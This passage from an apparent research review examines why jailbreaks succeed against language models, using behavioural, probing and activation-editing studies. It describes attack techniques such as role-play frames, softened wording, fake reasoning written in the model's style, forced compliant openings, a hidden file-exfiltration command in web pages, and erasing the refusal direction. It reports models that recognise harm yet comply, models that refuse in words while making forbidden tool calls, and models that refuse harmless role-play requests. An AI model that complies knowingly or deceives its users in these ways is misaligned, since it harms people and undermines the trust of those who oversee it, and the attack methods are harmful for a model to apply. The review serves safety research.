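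Claude resisted every role-play attack, but inside the same role-play prompts it also refused a harmless control request. A model that refused because it recognized harm would have answered the harmless request. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and Claude seems to have learned to refuse the format. Attacks in other formats still worked.

These models are several generations old, so their failure rates don't tell us how current products behave. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) asked five newer commercial models for help with 140 harmful scenarios, from human trafficking to scientific fraud. The rate of substantive help ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. The models ran inside GitHub's Copilot tool, whose own instructions and filters may have blocked some requests. Bugaud also used fairly direct requests rather than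 optimized attacks, so the low rates don't show how well the models would resist a determined attacker.

### Asking the model to judge the request

If a jailbreak works by hiding the harm in a request, a model should also miss that harm when asked to classify the prompt. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SDGO* with 500 prompts, each of which rewords a harmful request and nests it in an innocent-looking task. They had seven models answer the prompts and, in a separate query, classify them as harmful or harmless. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, classified all of them as harmful but resisted only 21%. Almost all the models classified more prompts as harmful than they resisted.

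This is a serious problem for a pure perception account, since the disguise was present both times and the model clearly had the knowledge to recognise the harm behind it. As with Millière's absurd stories, though, it may have used that knowledge only because the question directed its attention to harm.

The question was also easy. Ding and colleagues asked whether the prompt contained "any potentially negative, dangerous, unethical, illegal, or harmful content". Every prompt did, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100%.

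Results for smaller models were more mixed. In a further test with four kinds of attack, 81% of attempts succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B. In 62% of all cases, the model gave a harmful reply to a prompt that it also classified as harmful. In about 19%, it gave a harmful reply to a prompt that it failed to classify as harmful, as the perception account would predict. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures are 34%, 21% and 13%. In another 15% of cases, Llama replied safely to prompts that it classified as harmless.

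Other comparisons change more of the prompt. Bugaud wrote each scenario in two versions, one asking the model to identify the harm and the other asking for help in committing it. Across five open models, the share of cases in which a model both identified the harm well and gave substantive help ranged from 4% for human trafficking to 79% for designing surveillance systems. But asking a model to identify a harm reveals that there is one. The requests for help also added context, with 81% claiming an official role and 47% using engineering language. A model might have identified mass surveillance as harmful and still treated the official's request as legitimate.

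The differences between subjects are more informative than the size of the gap. In the scenarios about labour, the models never gave substantive help with exploiting migrants but helped to monitor workers 84% of the time. Bugaud points out that the subjects with the lowest compliance have dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies, while those with the highest don't. Safety training may have concentrated on recognized crimes. If so, some of the surveillance results aren't jailbreaks, because nobody had trained the models to refuse those requests. But requests in the low-compliance subjects also tended to name the crime plainly, so Bugaud's data can't separate gaps in training from the effect of technical language.

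### Judgment and conduct in the same exchange

A judgment a model makes while handling a request is better evidence than one it gives in a separate query. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models with access to software tools. Sometimes a model refused a harmful request in its text while making the tool call that carried it out. This happened 219 times even when the models' instructions stressed safety. In 167 of those cases the model made exactly one forbidden call and stopped, so the calls are hard to dismiss as exploration. A model that refuses in words has recognized some problem with the request, at least by the time it writes the refusal. The simplest explanation is that safety training changed what these models write in response to harmful requests, but only partly carried over to their tool calls.

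Some of this evidence is hard to interpret because of its timing. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after the harmful content. It interprets this to mean that the model is aware of the harm throughout, but the drive to produce coherent text suppresses that awareness. The disclaimers are equally consistent with the model recognising the harm only after it had written the harmful content. *HARC* found something similar inside models, where the harm signal could return after the answer had begun.

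The gap between judgment and conduct also appears without a jailbreak attempt or misleading prompt. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open models simulated workplace tasks in which they could take an action that a rule forbade. They asked each model either to judge the action or to choose what to do next. In 16 of 60 test scenarios, Qwen3-32B judged the action forbidden but still gave it a higher probability than the alternatives. A Mistral model did so in 35 scenarios and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. These results don't show that the models carried the action out, and many of the workplace breaches were much milder than the requests in jailbreak tests.

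When Chen and colleagues inserted a verdict of "block" into the prompt, the models' preferences shifted strongly. So a written verdict can influence what a model does next, even if the model would otherwise ignore a judgment it can make. This makes it more puzzling when a model writes the verdict itself and then complies with the request.

### Reading the reasoning of models that comply

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public test set. One automated judge checked each reply for harmful content, and another checked whether the reasoning had identified a risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe replies they analysed, the model had recognised the harm but complied anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

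*Self-Jailbreaking* found a similar pattern in models answering plain harmful requests. Depending on the model, about 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers followed reasoning in which the model argued its way past its own safeguards. In more than 85% of those cases, the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The other unsafe answers came without any such argument, which is closer to what the policy account predicts, because a model doesn't need to justify complying if nothing is stopping it.

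Models in role-play can also comply with a harmful request even when their reasoning acknowledges the risk, as Chowdhury and colleagues note, citing Qin and colleagues' 2026 work on "knowing-but-doing". That work connects the behaviour with moral disengagement, psychologists' term for the ways people excuse conduct that violates their own standards. Chowdhury and colleagues also measured the harm signal inside models and found it still strong at the request, which is consistent with this behaviour.

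Written reasoning is better evidence than a separate query, because the jailbreak is still in place when the model produces it. But it may not show what drove the reply. Models learn from text in which assistants mention risks, so a model may mention danger out of habit, without its later choices depending on what it wrote. Still, a model that correctly identifies what is dangerous about a particular request probably did not miss the harm entirely. Its reasons for going ahead are less trustworthy, since it may produce them after it is already set on answering. To find out whether a reason mattered, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

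### Being deceived and complying knowingly

Suppose a user falsely claims to be a pharmacist and asks how much of a drug would kill an adult. One model reasons that pharmacists need to know this to check prescriptions, and answers. Like a model that believes the hotwiring story, it has made only a factual mistake. Another model reasons that the answer could help someone commit murder, then gives it anyway with a warning. Only this second model has complied knowingly, although the two replies may be almost identical.

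Mao and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how common each case is. They sorted the replies in which a model had overridden its own judgment by how it had done so. For DeepSeek-R1, 57% relied on a warning, 41% reinterpreted the request as innocent, and 2% involved faulty logic. Combining these shares with the 93.7% gives the following breakdown of all its unsafe replies:

| What happened in the reasoning | Share of unsafe replies |
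|---|---|
| Recognized the harm and answered with a warning | 53% |
| Recognized the harm, then settled on an innocent reading | 38% |
| Recognized the harm, then reasoned badly | 2% |
| Never recognized the harm | 6% |

The model therefore knowingly complied in about half of the failures, far less than the 93.7% figure suggests. In most of the others, it either did not recognise the harm or recognised it at first but reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion before answering.

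Replies in which a model settled on an innocent reading are hard to classify. In the pharmacist example, the user supplied the false story. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, the model recognized that a question about building a bomb was dangerous, then supposed that the person asking could be a student. The requests in *Self-Jailbreaking* contained no cover story, so the models invented their own excuses. These excuses seem to have changed how the models represented the requests, because the measured harm signal in a small model, s1.1-7B, fell as the excuses accumulated. A strong pull towards complying may therefore cause a failure of perception. The toy formula can't represent this because it treats the pull (d) and the perceived harm (s) as independent.

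The warnings are ambiguous too. A model that adds one may have decided that helping matters more than the harm, which would be a failure of values. It may wrongly believe that a warning makes the answer safe, and so misjudge the consequences. Or it may have learned to attach warnings to answers on dangerous topics without deciding anything.

Researchers could help separate these possibilities by keeping the request fixed and making the cover story steadily less believable. A model deceived by the story should comply less often as the story becomes less plausible, and should stop once it is told that the story is false. Plausibility should matter much less if the model merely needs an excuse. If the model has only a narrow habit of refusing, its response should depend on the story's format, even when the story gives it no reason to help or refuse. Claude v1.3 behaved that way in 2023 when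 it refused a harmless request because it came inside a role-play.

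## Probe studies: whether a jailbroken model still recognises harm

A model's replies and written reasoning show how it interprets a request only after it has started to write. Researchers with access to the weights can probe the model earlier, while it is still processing the prompt. A weakened harm signal at that stage would support the perception account, while a strong one would point to values or policy.

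### How researchers measure harm inside a model

The usual method starts with a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. Researchers run the model on both and record its hidden state at one layer and one token, often the last token of the request. They average the hidden states for each set and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. This gives a direction, v, and a new prompt gets a score for how far its hidden state, h, lies along it:

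v = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of that difference

score = h · v

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two, with invented values. If the harmful average is (4, 1) and the harmless average is (0, −2), the difference is (4, 3). Dividing that by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6).

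| Prompt | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request | (4, 1) | 3.8 |
| Average harmless request | (0, −2) | −1.2 |
| Harmful request in jailbreak A | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| Harmful request in jailbreak B | (1, −1) | 0.2 |

Jailbreak A lowers the score a little, but the prompt still scores much closer to a harmful request than to a harmless one. Jailbreak B lowers it well below the midpoint of 1.3, so on this measure the model has mostly failed to recognise the harm.

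Some studies use cosine similarity instead, which divides the score by the length of h and so depends only on the angle. The two measures can disagree. Jailbreak A has a lower score than the average harmful request (3.0 versus 3.8) but a higher cosine similarity (0.95 versus 0.92), because its hidden state is shorter.

Another option is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the hidden state. A linear probe also gives a direction, the one that best separates the examples, which may differ from the line between the two averages.

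The choice of harmless examples matters with either method. *HARC* takes its harmful requests from a list of harmful instructions and its harmless ones from ordinary chatbot conversations. The two sets also differ in topic and phrasing, which the resulting direction may partly track. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery reduce this problem by having ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one that keeps most of the words and sentence structure.

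### Jailbreaks that lower the harm signal

Earlier work had found that Vicuna, an open chatbot, could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones during a jailbreak, but it covered only two kinds of attack. Ball and colleagues tested 26 kinds on 352 harmful requests, using seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models, but the size of the drop didn't correspond to how often an attack worked. The drop was largest in the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and much smaller in MPT 7B, another early open model. Poems, one of the two attacks that lowered the signal most, worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B and 30% on Qwen1.5 14B. A popular role-play prompt worked 97% and 98% of the time on the same models. Another role-play prompt lowered the signal comparatively little but worked about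 96% of the time on Qwen.

To explain the mismatch, Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise the harm without this triggering a refusal (the policy account), or that its drive to follow instructions may override refusal (the values account). The measurements don't support one over the other.

The averages also cover only successful attempts, which weakens the evidence linking the drop to success. A better test of the perception account would be whether failed attempts with the same attack lowered the signal less.

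The token at which the harm signal is measured may also matter. If an attack adds text after the harmful request, the last token belongs to that text, and the signal there could be low even if the model had detected the harm earlier. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a harm direction averaged over the whole instruction, they reached similar conclusions, but the drops were smaller in every model except MPT.

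They also calculated how each kind of jailbreak changes the hidden state on average. Very different attacks changed it in similar ways, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model. In every model they compared except MPT, these changes pointed partly away from harm. However, the changes were only slightly less similar after the harm component was removed, so the attacks must have something else in common. Their experiments with editing hidden states also suggested that lower perceived harm is an important mechanism in most of the models but not the only one.

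### Harm at the request, refusal at the reply

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues measured harm and refusal at different places in the prompt. They had noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often when the special markers after the user's text were missing, which suggested that the refusal might form at the markers, after the model had read the whole request.

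To test this, they looked at plain requests that chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 had handled wrongly, either by answering something harmful or by refusing something harmless. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered looked like other harmful requests, but at the last marker they looked like harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. They also checked the neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

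In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees, so a prompt can score high on one and low on the other.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the markers could be wrong, because the hidden state there might still track harm that the model has misjudged. Because measurements alone can't rule this out, they also shifted the hidden states and asked the model about harm directly. In reply to a reader's question, they added that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description. The direction may encode a tendency to produce refusal words more than a decision to decline.

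They then measured three kinds of jailbreak: strings of characters appended to a request, persuasive rewordings, and templates that wrap the request in a scenario or a set of rules. Jailbreak prompts had a weak refusal signal overall and were closer to the requests that models answer, but the harm signal stayed strong for some of them. According to a later summary in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), the harm signal often survives when an attack wraps the request, but persuasive rewording can lower it.

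Even among persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, a classifier based on the model's own harm signal correctly flagged 75%. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safeguard classifier, flagged 17.8%. So most of these jailbreaks succeeded although the model's hidden states contained enough information to identify them. The remaining quarter fit the perception account better.

These results are compatible with those of Ball and colleagues because the two teams asked different questions. Ball's team asked whether a jailbreak lowers the harm signal compared with a plain harmful request, while Zhao's team asked whether the prompt still looks more harmful than harmless. For jailbreak A in the numerical example, the answer to both questions is yes.

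### Softer wording and hidden requests

The clearest evidence that a jailbreak can hide harm comes from rewording harmful requests less bluntly. Karne prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the aim of each request the same. In eight attempts at each version, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, helped at least once with 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

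Karne had the answers graded against the original requests, in case the indirect versions were just milder requests that Gemma could answer without failing. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when blunt but answered when softened, 86% produced at least one answer that two separate graders both judged harmful.

For those 344 requests, the harm signal was on average 3.8 standard deviations lower in the softer version, with the standard deviation measured across ordinary prompts. At every level of bluntness, the requests that Gemma answered scored only 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while the ones it refused scored 3.1 to 4.9 above. This fits the perception account, which predicts that the model answers because it registers less harm, even though the aim is the same. But the refusal signal also fell, so the measurements don't show which drop changed the reply.

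Whether the model recognises the harm may have no yes-or-no answer, because it depends on how many false alarms one is willing to accept. A threshold on the harm signal that flags 1% of ordinary prompts flagged 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. A threshold that flags 10% of ordinary prompts flagged about half of them. The signal had weakened but not disappeared.

Encoded and obfuscated requests should provide even better evidence for the perception account, since the model has to decode them before it can recognise any harm, but there is surprisingly little direct evidence. Ball and colleagues drew on a collection of attacks that included two standard encodings, but left both out of their study. The nearest substitute is the coding attack in *HARC*, which suppressed both the harm signal and the refusal signal.

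But the coding attack worked on only 35% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 42% of requests to Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 47% and 75% for PAIR. Some harm signal also appeared once the model was writing its reply, so it did recognise some of the harm in what it was producing. And a direction found using plain requests may not work for code. If the model represents harm in code along a different direction, the reading will be low even though the model has recognised the harm.

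*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to determine with a probe whether encoding a prompt weakens the harm signal or only its effect on the reply. The researchers tried to do this but withdrew the attempt. For a related probe that reads the content of encoded prompts, a standard statistical test would have supported positive results for 14 encodings, but only two held up against a control in which decoding was impossible.

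The studies that measured both signals suggest a rough pattern:

| What the attack does to the request | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal before the reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a role-play frame | Intact | Suppressed | *HARC* |
| Wraps it in a template | Often strong | Suppressed | Zhao and colleagues |
| Softens the wording | Lower | Lower | Karne |
| Presents it as a coding task | Suppressed | Suppressed | *HARC* |
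| Rewrites it repeatedly (PAIR) | Below zero | Raised | *HARC* |

Attacks tend to lower the harm signal when they change how the request reads, but not when they leave it plainly stated. The pattern is approximate, since the role-play prompts that Ball's team tested also lowered the signal somewhat. A single reading can also mislead. The refusal signal rose in successful PAIR attacks, so it doesn't reliably predict what the model will do.

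### Mistaking who is speaking

A model can judge the harm in a request correctly and still misidentify the speaker, and a probe for harm would not detect that error.

Ye and colleagues therefore built probes to identify the source of a text. They took passages from ordinary web pages and made five copies of each, tagged as system instructions, a user's message, the model's own reasoning, its reply, or the output of a tool. Because the copies differed only in their tags, the probes could learn only how the tags change the hidden states. The researchers then tested the probes on text whose style did not match its tags.

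One test used a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. On average, the probe gave a probability of 85% that the model's reasoning was reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation carried user tags. In the last case, it gave a 2% probability that the reasoning came from the user. In four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, text written in the style of a user but tagged as a tool's output also registered as user text, with average probabilities of 76% to 88%.

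This matters for jailbreaks because a model is supposed to trust its own reasoning. The researchers wrote an attack that adds fake reasoning in the target model's style to a harmful request. They tested it on six OpenAI models that had complied with at most 4% of plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks. Under the new attack, three of the models complied more than 80% of the time, and the GPT-5 models complied between 17% and 52% of the time.

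The content of the fake reasoning hardly mattered. Absurd reasons, such as what the user was wearing, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%. But when the researchers reworded the reasoning to remove the model's characteristic style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. These results fit the explanation that the model mistook the text for its own conclusions. They are hard to explain if the argument persuaded the model or a believable cover story deceived it.

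The probe readings are consistent with this. On average, the probe assigned the fake reasoning a 79% probability of being the model's own, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. The figure for the reworded version was 29%. The researchers also sorted 626 attempts by this probability, measured before the model began writing. The attack succeeded in 9% of the attempts with the lowest probabilities and 90% of those with the highest.

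Part of that trend may come from pooling the two versions of the attack, since rewording lowered both the confusion and the success rate. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers hid a command to send out a private file in web pages that an AI agent was summarising, and varied only the text around the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least strongly as user text to 70% where it registered most strongly. The relationship held even among versions of the surrounding text that made the same claim about who was speaking.

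Another possible explanation is that text in the style of a model's reasoning usually comes just before an answer, so the model may have learned to continue with one, whoever wrote the reasoning. The probes also measure only the perceived source, so they don't show whether the harm signal stayed strong during these attacks. In the toy formula, s could remain at 0.95 while the mistaken source raised d, and the failure would look like one of values. To separate these cases, researchers would need to measure both harm and perceived source in the same attack.

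Role confusion is still the best argument that a strong harm signal doesn't rule out the perception account. It explains attacks that imitate a trusted source, but it is less helpful in explaining requests written as poems or polite questions, which need not impersonate anyone.

### Limits of the evidence

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. After Zhao's team retrained models to accept harmful instructions, the models complied, but the harm signal barely changed. Only experiments that change the signal can show whether the reply depends on it.

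The signal may also reflect how bluntly a request is worded. Karne derived a direction for bluntness using only harmless requests, and adding it to a safeguard classifier's hidden states raised the classifier's harm reading by up to 3.8 standard deviations. If language models also treat bluntness as a sign of harm, softer wording really does make them worse at recognising harm. But if bluntness affects only the probe's reading, a lower reading is much weaker evidence of why the model answered.

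A single direction can also miss a lot of information. In the numerical example, a prompt with the hidden state (0, 5) scores 3.0, the same as jailbreak A, although it lies further from the average harmful request than the average harmless request does. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction can vary from one kind of risk to another, so a direction averaged over all of them may work poorly for some requests. The choice of layer also matters. *HARC* finds that in Llama 3.1 8B the harm and refusal directions are almost perpendicular at layer 27 but nearly coincide at layer 12, where one could easily be mistaken for the other.

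Nearly all of this work uses open models, most of them small, because outside researchers can't record the hidden states of closed ones. Ye and colleagues could probe the gpt-oss models but not the GPT-5 models, which resisted the same attack better. They may be better at telling who is speaking, or they may have learned to refuse requests that look like this attack. We can't tell which from the success rates alone.

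## Intervention studies: what links recognising harm to refusing

Probes can't show whether a reply depends on the harm signal, so researchers keep the prompt the same, change the hidden states and see whether the reply changes. If strengthening the harm signal turns an answer into a refusal, the signal can cause refusals.

Researchers mostly edit a model's hidden states by adding a direction, removing whatever lies along a direction, or copying in activity recorded while the model processed a different prompt. In the two-number example used earlier for probes, the average harmful request had the hidden state (4, 1) and the average harmless request had (0, −2). Adding the difference, (4, 3), to the harmless state gives the harmful one. If the model then refuses a harmless request, something in that difference causes refusal. It could be perceived harm, a readiness to refuse or both, because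 the difference contains everything that separates the two sets of prompts.

Edits also need controls, since a large enough change can disrupt a reply for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) stopped a small model from refusing harmful requests by forcing its replies to begin with a compliant phrase. Replacing the hidden state at the start of the reply with the average state for harmful requests brought refusals back to 100%, but so did replacing it with the average state for harmless requests. The edit had simply interrupted the compliant reply, and the model fell back on refusing.

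### The refusal direction

Much of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests at the markers before the reply, and chose the direction of difference that most influenced refusal. When they erased that direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

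The yoga reply shows why the result is hard to interpret. The model declined and described a harmless activity as dangerous, so the edit may have changed how much harm the model perceived. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". In the toy formula, erasing the direction could lower perceived harm (s), the weight on avoiding harm (w) or the link from recognition to reply (g), and any of these would reduce refusals.

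"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also examines how one jailbreak affects the refusal signal, which is the model's activation along that direction. The jailbreak was a gibberish string, found by automated search and added to 128 harmful requests to a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The string lowered the refusal signal to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. The paper traces part of the drop to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The eight heads that normally contributed most to the refusal signal had shifted their attention from the request to the string.

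This looks like a perception failure, at least in those heads, which no longer attended to the harmful words. But earlier work found that such strings barely change a model's representation of harm, so other parts of the model may still have detected the harm. The experiment covered only one model and one string.

Later studies found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that controlled refusal in every model it tested, as did any mixture of them with positive weights. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacked an ability or enough information. Each type had its own direction, but adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests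 of all kinds, including harmless ones. The types probably share a core of refusal features, while other features shape how the model words each type. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that the original single-direction result came from English prompts.

Zhao and colleagues separated recognising harm from refusing. This complication was more important for explaining jailbreaks because it gave researchers a reason to look for where the connection between the two fails.

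### Taking a role-play jailbreak apart

Chowdhury and colleagues built matched pairs of harmful and harmless role-play prompts. They took 920 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless version of each by hand, removing the harmful goal but keeping the topic, grammatical form and requested output. They then put both versions into the same four role-plays. Because the paired prompts differ so little, the difference between a model's hidden states for each should reflect harm more than topic or style.

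Averaged over the four role-plays, refusal rates for harmful requests fell from 41–99%, depending on the model and test set, to 0–10%.

To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers calculated the gap between harmful and harmless requests with and without the role-play:

r = harmful average − harmless average, for plain requests

δ = harmful average − harmless average, for the same requests in role-play

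ratio = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A ratio of 1 means that the role-play left the gap at full size along its original direction, and 0 means that none of the gap remains along that direction. They calculated the ratio over the tokens of the request, calling it harmfulness retention, and over the markers that introduce the reply, calling it refusal transfer.

Suppose r is (4, 3) at both the request and the markers, so r · r is 25. If δ is (3.2, 2.4) at the request, the ratio there is 20/25, or 0.8. If δ is (1, −0.5) at the markers, the ratio there is 2.5/25, or 0.1. In this example, the model keeps most of the distinction while reading the request but has lost most of it by the time it starts to answer.

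The real results look much like this. The table gives AdvBench averages over the last quarter of each model's layers, with separate figures for requests where the role-play ended the refusal and requests the model still refused.

| Model | Harm retained, refusal ended | Harm retained, still refused | Refusal transfer, refusal ended | Refusal transfer, still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
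| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | none refused | 0.07 | none refused |

The models retained about as much of the harm signal when role-play succeeded as when it failed, but the gap at the start of the reply was two to three times larger when the model still refused. The pattern was the same on HarmBench. If role-play worked by hiding harm, the models should have retained less of the harm signal when it succeeded. This is strong evidence against the perception account, at least for role-plays that leave the request clearly visible.

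It is weaker evidence for a broken link, because a model that is about to answer both a harmful request and its harmless partner will probably be in a similar state for both, whatever causes it to answer the harmful one. The signal at the request is also preserved partly because these models process text from left to right, so instructions placed after the request can't change the hidden states already computed for it.

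The researchers therefore tried to repair the gap. They left the role-play in the prompt and changed only the hidden states at the markers:

repaired state = state + α × (r − δ)

Here r and δ are the gaps at the markers, and α sets the strength of the edit. At the best settings, Llama refused 100% of the requests that the role-play had stopped it from refusing, under all four role-plays and on both test sets. The best results for Gemma ranged from 76% to 100%, and for Qwen2.5 from 71% to 100%. In Qwen3, the repair raised refusals by 99 percentage points under one role-play but by only 0.2 under another. The opposite edit, which weakened the gap in plain harmful requests, reduced refusals.

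The hidden states just before the reply can control whether these models refuse. The success rates are biased upward, though, because the researchers built and tested each repair on the same requests and reported the best of many settings.

### Which parts of the role-play matter

The same team split each role-play into a persona, a scenario and a set of instructions about the task and the answer. They tested all eight combinations on 457 of the harmful requests. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

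| Parts present | Gave harmful help | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The remaining replies neither refused nor gave harmful help, so refusal rates alone don't measure how often the models gave harmful help. The models refused about as often when given a persona and a scenario as when given a scenario and instructions, but they gave harmful help much less often with the persona and scenario.

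The three parts have little effect separately but a large effect together. Some of this would happen even if they acted independently, since a small added effect matters more when a model is close to evenly split between helping and refusing. But if each part added a fixed amount to the log-odds of helping, the three together would produce harmful help about 41% of the time, and the actual figure is 80%. The parts seem to reinforce each other, as they would if the model responded to the situation as a whole and not to separate trigger phrases. The 41% estimate is rough because it uses averages across models and requests. An automated judge labelled the replies, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that changing its uncertain labels could reverse some of the finer interactions.

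They then tried to undo the scenario's effect inside the model. They left the scenario in the prompt but shifted the hidden states at the markers towards their average without it. When there was no persona, this cut harmful help by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. They had fixed the settings before this test, although earlier analyses had used most of the same requests.

After the edit, Gemma refused 89% of the harmless partner requests, up from 1%, and Llama refused 34%, up from less than 1%. These increases make it hard to describe the edit as repairing the link. In the toy formula, restoring the link (g) makes refusal depend on perceived harm again, so the models should refuse harmless requests about as rarely as they do outside role-play. The edit to Gemma looks more like a general push towards refusing. Qwen3 refused almost no additional harmless requests, but its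 help with harmful requests also fell the least.

In Llama, the researchers traced part of the scenario's effect to three attention heads. When they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs recorded without the scenario, harmful help fell by 56 percentage points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads didn't reproduce this drop. The researchers suspected that the three heads distinguished instructions to act something out from instructions to analyse it, but the effect also varied between wordings of the same instruction, so they couldn't say what the heads represent.

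### Forcing the first words of the reply

Role-play changes what the model reads before it answers. Kwon studied an attack that only makes the answer start with a compliant phrase. By then the model has processed the request and can't revise the hidden states it computed, so the attack can't weaken the harm signal in them. Kwon could still test whether that signal was strong to begin with and examine why it didn't produce a refusal.

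On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the forced opening cut refusals from 100% to 3%. On a scale from 0 to 1, a harm probe averaged 0.975 on the requests the model now answered and 0.055 on harmless ones. The pattern was similar in three other models with up to 3.8 billion parameters. The forced opening was somewhat less effective on larger models, cutting refusals to 24% in a model with 7 billion parameters and 15% in one with 14 billion. Kwon is an independent researcher working alone and ran the full set of experiments on only two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, so the results need repeating elsewhere.

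The harm signal was still related to whether the model refused. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. When a refused request was compared with an answered one, the probe rated the refused one as more harmful 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer (chance is 50%). The toy formula predicts this when the pull towards complying (d) is moderate. When d is very large, even a clearly harmful request falls below the threshold for refusal.

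Kwon then tried several ways of restoring refusal while leaving the forced opening in place:

| Edit to Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusals after the edit | Refusals after a matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction during the reply | 48% | 14% |
| Add the difference between the model's refusing and complying states | 74% | 0% |
| Cut the early reply's attention to the forced opening | 24% | 1% |

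The first two controls used random directions of the same size, and the third removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt. A stronger harm signal during the reply therefore makes refusal more likely. But the random directions also worked 14% of the time on average, and some worked up to 60%, so part of the 48% is probably due to disruption.

The more complete edit worked better and was also quite selective, raising refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. Kwon had calculated the difference on other requests, so this result, unlike those for the best role-play repairs, shows that the edit carries over to new requests. The model seems to need more than perceived harm in order to refuse. A probe that used the whole hidden state also predicted refusals better than any single direction did.

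Timing also mattered. Adding the harm direction over the first half of a short stretch of the reply restored 42% of refusals, about as many as adding it over the whole stretch. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. This fits the idea that safety training mainly affects the early tokens of a reply, although the window here was longer than the first word or two.

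The most informative experiment used a base model, which had no trained refusals for the attack to suppress. Cutting its early attention to the forced opening reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. A larger base model, with 7 billion parameters, gave almost the same result. The opening therefore strongly influences the text that follows even in a model without safety training. Kwon concludes that the attack works mainly through a model's ordinary tendency to continue a text.

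Once that hold weakened, the safety-trained model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability towards words of refusal as the base model did. The safety-trained model could still refuse, but it took an intervention to bring refusal back.

### Attention heads that pull in opposite directions

Deng, Yang and colleagues (*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, 2026) found a similar conflict by switching off individual attention heads. Their attack takes a phrase that invites the model to continue and moves it from inside the user's message to just after it. Models then comply much more often, even though the words are the same.

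The researchers studied the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made the attack more successful, and a continuation head if switching it off made the attack less successful. In Llama 2, amplifying three safety heads cut the attack's success rate on one test set from 58% to 16%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 92%.

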